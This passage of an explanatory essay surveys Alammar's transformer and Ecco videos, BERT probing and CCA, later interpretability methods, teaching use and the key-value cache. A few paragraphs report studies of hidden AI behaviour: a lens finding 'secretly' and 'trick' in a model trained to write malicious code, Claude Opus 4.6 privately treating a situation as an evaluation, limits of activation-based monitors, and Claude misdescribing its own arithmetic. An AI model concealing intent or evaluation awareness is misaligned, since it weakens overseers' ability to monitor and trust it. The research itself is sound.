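Alammar focuses on accuracy, which drops at layers 2 and 3 for the feed-forward activations but keeps rising for the hidden states. He finds it curious that BERT builds up grammatical information while its feed-forward networks have less of it. He suggests that different layers may store different parts of this information, which the model then assembles.

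The feed-forward activations score higher on selectivity, with 34.6 at layer 3 compared with 23.9 for the hidden states. The paper's rule is that higher selectivity makes it more likely that a probe extracted part of speech and did not just memorize words. By that rule, the feed-forward result at layer 3 is stronger evidence of grammatical information, despite its lower accuracy.

Between layers 1 and 3, the feed-forward probe lost 28 points on random labels (the control column) but under 9 on real ones. Each word's identity probably became harder to read, which would lower both scores, since knowing a word is often enough to know its part of speech. The probes may also have trained less well on those two layers. Either way, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the networks contained less grammar. High selectivity doesn't prove that they contained more, because it also rises when memorizing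 becomes harder.

This may not be a puzzle, because the residual connections can preserve information from earlier layers whatever a feed-forward network adds. The paper's broader finding is better supported, since the two accuracies are within two points of each other at every layer except 2 and 3.

This kind of probe can't show that BERT uses the information. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but warn researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from it. A stricter test, amnesic probing, removes a property from the vectors and checks whether the model's predictions change.

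### Canonical correlation analysis

The longest of these videos is about canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which measures how similar two sets of vectors are when both come from the same tokens. Matching neurons one by one doesn't work well, because two layers can hold the same information in different arrangements. For example, if one layer has two neurons with outputs x and y, and another has two with outputs x + y and x − y, either layer can be calculated from the other with simple arithmetic. But if x and y vary independently and by the same amount, no neuron in the first layer has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the second.

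CCA looks for a weighted combination of neurons in each layer such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = max corr(Xa, Yb)

X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per token, and a and b are the weights. CCA then finds further pairs of combinations, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and a summary score averages the pairs' correlations. The score is 0 when the layers are uncorrelated and 1 when each is a linear transformation of the other, as in the example.

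*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) presented a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards directions with little variation. Researchers used it to compare image networks at different stages of training and found that the early layers reach their final form before the later ones (Google Research, *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?*, 2018). Ecco includes this version and several related methods, and Alammar uses one of them to compare hidden states with feed-forward activations in a compressed BERT.

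A high score shows that the two sets of vectors vary together, but not what they represent. It can also be meaningless on a short text. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tokens, plain CCA can find a perfect match even for random numbers, so for 3,072 neurons a user needs many thousands of tokens.

### Ecco and the field since 2021

Ecco is no longer under active development. Its latest release, version 0.1.2, dates to 9 January 2022, according to RepositoryStats, a site that tracks software projects. PyPI still offered that version in November 2026, with the warning "Not production ready". The security company Snyk rated the project's maintenance "Inactive" in December 2024, although someone had changed the code about three months earlier.

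*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer library that does similar work for models from early BERT variants to current large language models. It offers saliency-style scores for classification and text generation, and also explains outputs through concepts it extracts from a model's activations.

Researchers have improved the layer-by-layer readout several times. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it tends to skip to the final answer when a problem has unstated intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, measures how small changes to a hidden state affect the model's later output and averages this over many texts. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, this lens revealed the words "secretly" and "trick" inside a model trained to write malicious code. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in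 *Circuits Updates*, report early results from a further version that leaves out the noisiest measurements and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

Interest in single neurons has also returned. Many researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and by 2024 they were training additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that these researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Increasing the neurons' activations changed a model's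 behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer approach that translates activations into sentences. One language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

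The goals of the field have changed too. Google DeepMind's team explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) why it moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's team has also changed its focus. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside models, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

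One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading their text. Alammar's paper had the more modest aims of debugging and building intuition, and it does not discuss this danger. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

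## How the videos are used in teaching

University courses use Alammar's posts much more than his videos. The clearest exception is a machine learning course from WestGrid, an organisation that provided computing for researchers in western Canada. The course gave "The Narrated Transformer" its own module. Apart from the video, the module has only a short introduction, a link to the 2017 transformer paper and a space for questions. The instructor calls the video the best resource they have found for easing into a very complex subject.

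At Calvin University in Michigan, the optional supplemental materials for the spring 2026 course CS 375 include "A Gentle Visual Intro to Transformer Models", a talk Alammar gave for the AI company Hugging Face. The instructor refers students who like the talk to Alammar's YouTube channel but doesn't recommend a specific video there.

The posts appear in more course materials. Stanford recommended "The Illustrated Transformer" as reading for Andrej Karpathy's opening lecture in a 2023 seminar, along with the original paper and an annotated version of its code. SUPAERO Data Science, a programme at a French aerospace engineering school, offers the post as an additional resource alongside its own code notebooks. The University of Tartu's *Transformerid* (2026), an Estonian course on transformers, puts it first in a list of further resources.

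MIT's list of recommended material for its language processing course 6.861 includes three of Alammar's blog posts, on neural translation, the transformer and BERT. The list's YouTube section includes a talk by the transformer's inventors and Chris McCormick's series on BERT, but none of Alammar's videos.

Lecturers have practical reasons to prefer the post to the video. They can put one of its figures on a slide and talk over it, which is harder to do with a narrated video. Lecture slides from 2023–24 at the Athens University of Economics and Business combine Alammar's diagrams with details that his post leaves out, such as dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's numbers to zero during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Alammar also links the post to a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial reuse with credit. Volunteers have translated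 the post into ten languages, and it came out two years before the video. The number of courses that link to the post is therefore poor evidence that it explains the transformer better than the video does.

### The talk and the course that followed

Alammar gave the Hugging Face talk in November 2021, at an event for the second part of the company's free online course. It runs 29 minutes, almost exactly as long as "The Narrated Transformer". The chapter list in Class Central's *A Gentle Visual Intro to Transformer Models* starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general text before it is adapted to a particular task. The list continues with architecture, language models, tokenization and embedding, and ends with scaling and audience questions.

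This order suits people who mostly download pretrained models from Hugging Face, because they have a reason to care about pretraining before they know what a transformer block contains. The talk covers attention but, unlike the 2020 video, has no separate chapters on self-attention and the feed-forward network.

The larger successor, *How Transformer LLMs Work*, came out on 5 February 2025. Alammar and Grootendorst (2025) teach this beginners' course for the online school DeepLearning.AI in 13 videos totaling 95 minutes. The advertised length of 1 hour 44 minutes includes a ten-minute quiz. The table groups the lessons by subject and leaves out introductions and the 19-second conclusion.

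| Subject | 2020 video | 2025 course |
|---|---|---|
| Older ways of representing text | None | 11:22 |
| Embeddings | 4:29 | 5:00 |
| Overview of the transformer | 2:53 | 14:04 |
| The transformer block and self-attention | 4:58 | 17:15 |
| Tokenization | 4:43 | 11:51, with code |
| Training | 2:50 | No separate lesson |
| Output and probabilities | 5:19 | No separate lesson |
| A model in code | Linked notebook | 9:56 |
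| Newer kinds of attention | None | 10:38 |
| Mixture of experts | None | 9:27 |

The course begins with some history. The bag-of-words model represents a text by counting its words, so it can't tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog." Word2vec, which comes next, gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Students see these two problems before the course introduces attention, which helps solve them. The 2020 video motivates attention with the limits of the feed-forward network.

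Students compare the tokenizers of different models in one lesson with code and explore a model through Hugging Face's Transformers library in the other. Alammar and Grootendorst say the course should prepare people to read papers describing new models and understand the details, which is more ambitious than the "gentler approach" Alammar promised in 2020.

The lesson on recent improvements is the most useful addition for that purpose. It covers the key-value cache, which is the name for the saved keys and values of earlier tokens, and the designs that make it smaller. The size of the cache is

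bytes = 2 × blocks × sets × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model saves both keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks and 128 numbers in each key, and it typically uses two bytes per number. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the three main designs would need these amounts of memory:

| Design | Sets of keys and values per block | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention, as in 2017 | 32 | 52 GB |
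| Grouped-query attention, which Llama uses | 8 | 13 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 1.6 GB |

Multi-query attention saves the most memory but can make a model's answers worse, so many developers chose the compromise in the middle row. The lesson also covers sparse attention, where each token can use only some of the earlier tokens.

The last main lesson is on mixture of experts. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, is a model of this kind. It has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. A computer still has to keep all 47 billion available, because the next token may need different experts.

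By December 2025, Alammar had replaced the video in "The Illustrated Transformer" with this course, so anyone who follows a link to the post from a course like Tartu's will probably find the newer lessons first. The 2020 video still has an advantage for teachers, who can assign it as a single half-hour on YouTube. DeepLearning.AI says the course is free "for a limited time" while its learning platform is in beta.

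### Whether narration and animation help

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test comparing Alammar's videos with his posts. A direct comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of narration, because the videos and posts cover different topics in a different order. In a fair test, one group would watch "The Narrated Transformer Language Model" and another would read its transcript with still pictures, then both would try to solve new problems.

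Psychologists have done this kind of experiment with other topics. In four experiments reported in *When Static Media Promote Active Learning* (2005), Richard Mayer and colleagues taught college students about lightning, toilet tanks, ocean waves and car brakes. Some students watched a narrated animation on a computer, while others got the same words and graphics as text and still diagrams on paper. The researchers then tested what the students remembered and whether they could apply it. The paper group did significantly better in four of the eight comparisons, and the other four showed no significant difference. Mayer and colleagues suggest that still diagrams make learners work out what changes from one picture to the next, and let them go at their own speed.

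Later evidence is more favorable to animation. In *Does Animation Enhance Learning?* (2016), Sandra Berney and Mireille Bétrancourt conducted a meta-analysis of 61 studies comparing animated with static graphics. They found an average advantage for animation of 0.23 standard deviations, which means that the average student who saw the animation would score higher than about 59% of those who saw still pictures. The advantage was clearer when the animation came with spoken commentary.

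These results apply only loosely to Alammar's videos. An animation of brakes or waves can show the motion that students need to learn about, but nothing visibly moves in a transformer, so an animated vector rising through a stack of blocks is a metaphor for a series of calculations. Animation probably helps most with steps that happen in order, such as writing text token by token. It helps less with matrix multiplication, where students need to look back and forth between the numbers. YouTube viewers can also pause and rewind, which many of the laboratory lessons didn't allow.

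In a December 2025 Hacker News discussion of "The Illustrated Transformer", one commenter advised people to build a transformer themselves in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, because they would never truly understand it from videos alone. Calvin University's CS 376 partly takes this approach, having students work through self-attention by hand and later implement it in code.

### Other visual explanations

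The best-known alternative is 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's mathematics channel, which had over 6 million subscribers in 2024. Simon Willison, the programmer who had recommended Alammar's GPT-3 post four years earlier, called Sanderson's video on attention "by far the clearest explanation" of the topic he had seen. Sanderson makes his animations with manim, a Python library he wrote for the purpose, as Willison explains in *3Blue1Brown*. A program can calculate exactly how a vector should move, while Alammar arranges his figures by hand in Keynote. Sanderson spends 26 minutes on attention alone, compared with two and a half minutes in "The Narrated Transformer". His video is a better choice for learning the matrix calculations, and Alammar's for seeing the whole process from text to prediction in one sitting.

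Transformer Explainer, an interactive tool from researchers at Georgia Tech, runs the smallest GPT-2 in a web browser, so users can type their own text and see which tokens receive attention. They can also change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The notes in Calvin University's *Week 1* explain that the program divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. Suppose the logits after "the Shawshank" are again 9 for "Redemption", 7 for "prison" and 6 for "State".

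| Temperature | "Redemption" | "prison" | "State" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

A video can show a table like this, but a slider lets a student guess what a value will do and check immediately.

Calvin University used all these explanations in CS 376 in spring 2025. The readings included 3Blue1Brown's material and LLM Visualization, a detailed interactive walkthrough of a model. The class used Transformer Explainer in a session on self-attention, and the instructor listed Alammar and Grootendorst's course as a supplement for students who wanted a second explanation.

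Students seem to benefit from having several explanations. One person in the Hacker News discussion said the transformer "really clicked" after they used Alammar's post, Transformer Explainer and 3Blue1Brown's videos together. Another had watched 3Blue1Brown's videos and still didn't understand queries and keys. Someone suggested thinking of attention as kernel smoothing, a much older statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on the most similar cases.

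For example, an estate agent could estimate the price of a house from two recent sales. If the house is a lot like one that sold for €300,000 and a little like one that sold for €400,000, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an estimate of €330,000. The description of the house for sale is the query, the descriptions of the sold houses are the keys, and their prices are the values. The main difference is that a transformer learns during training what should count as similar and what to average. This comparison may work better than Alammar's filing cabinet for people who know some statistics, because it explains why the output is a blend and not the contents of one folder.

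### Whether the architecture explains behaviour

In the same Hacker News discussion, one commenter said that Alammar and Grootendorst's book had been a lifesaver when their team decided to use language models. Another didn't see why anyone would need to understand transformers for that. The second commenter described a language model as "a synthetic human performing reasoning" that sometimes fails, and argued that people can learn how it fails only from their own or other people's experience with its output.

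The main reply came from someone who had noticed a substantial difference between engineers who understand language models and those who treat them as a magic box. They argued that the second group overestimates the models and overlooks possible failures, while the first group is more sceptical of good early results and writes better tests. They added that engineers who run open models on their own machines can observe and control much more than those who send requests to a company's service.

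They also proposed a test for any AI engineer, which is to explain speculative decoding. This technique speeds up a large model with the help of a small one. The small model quickly drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small one gave it q, the system accepts the token with probability

min(1, p / q)

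If the small model gave "Redemption" a probability of 90% and the large one gives it 84%, the system keeps it 93% of the time. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one did. The final text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. The method saves time because a transformer can process many known tokens in parallel but normally generates new ones one at a time. Anyone who understands Alammar's account of the architecture can see why this works.

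The architecture explains a model's speed, memory use and cost, as speculative decoding shows. It is a much weaker guide to what a model will get right or wrong, which is what the objection was about. Most of the description in "The Narrated Transformer" applies both to GPT-2 and to far more capable recent models. Their abilities differ largely because of their size, data and training.

In the question-and-answer notes for CS 376, the instructor says they had expected typos to give language models more trouble, because a misspelled word often splits into unfamiliar tokens. They now think the most likely explanation for the models' better performance is that most typos have already appeared somewhere on the internet. The instructor's prediction was reasonable given the architecture, but the answer depended on the training data.

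Another student asked why a chatbot seems to get worse as a conversation grows longer. The architecture is part of the answer here, because the method for encoding positions can limit the length of the input and self-attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. Calvin University's instructor also points to training, since a model needs examples of long documents and conversations to learn how to use them.

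How much of this a person needs to know depends on their work. Full Stack Deep Learning taught the transformer decoder in a 2023 bootcamp for people who build AI products, but told them they didn't need to be able to code one. That seems about right for people who use models through a company's service, since they will usually learn more about a model's mistakes by testing it on their own tasks than by studying queries and keys.

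Experience with a model's output also has limits. CS 376 assigned "Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model", a 2025 article in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The researchers couldn't have discovered the two paths from a diagram of the transformer or by talking to the model. They had to look at its activations, as Alammar had encouraged people to do with Ecco.
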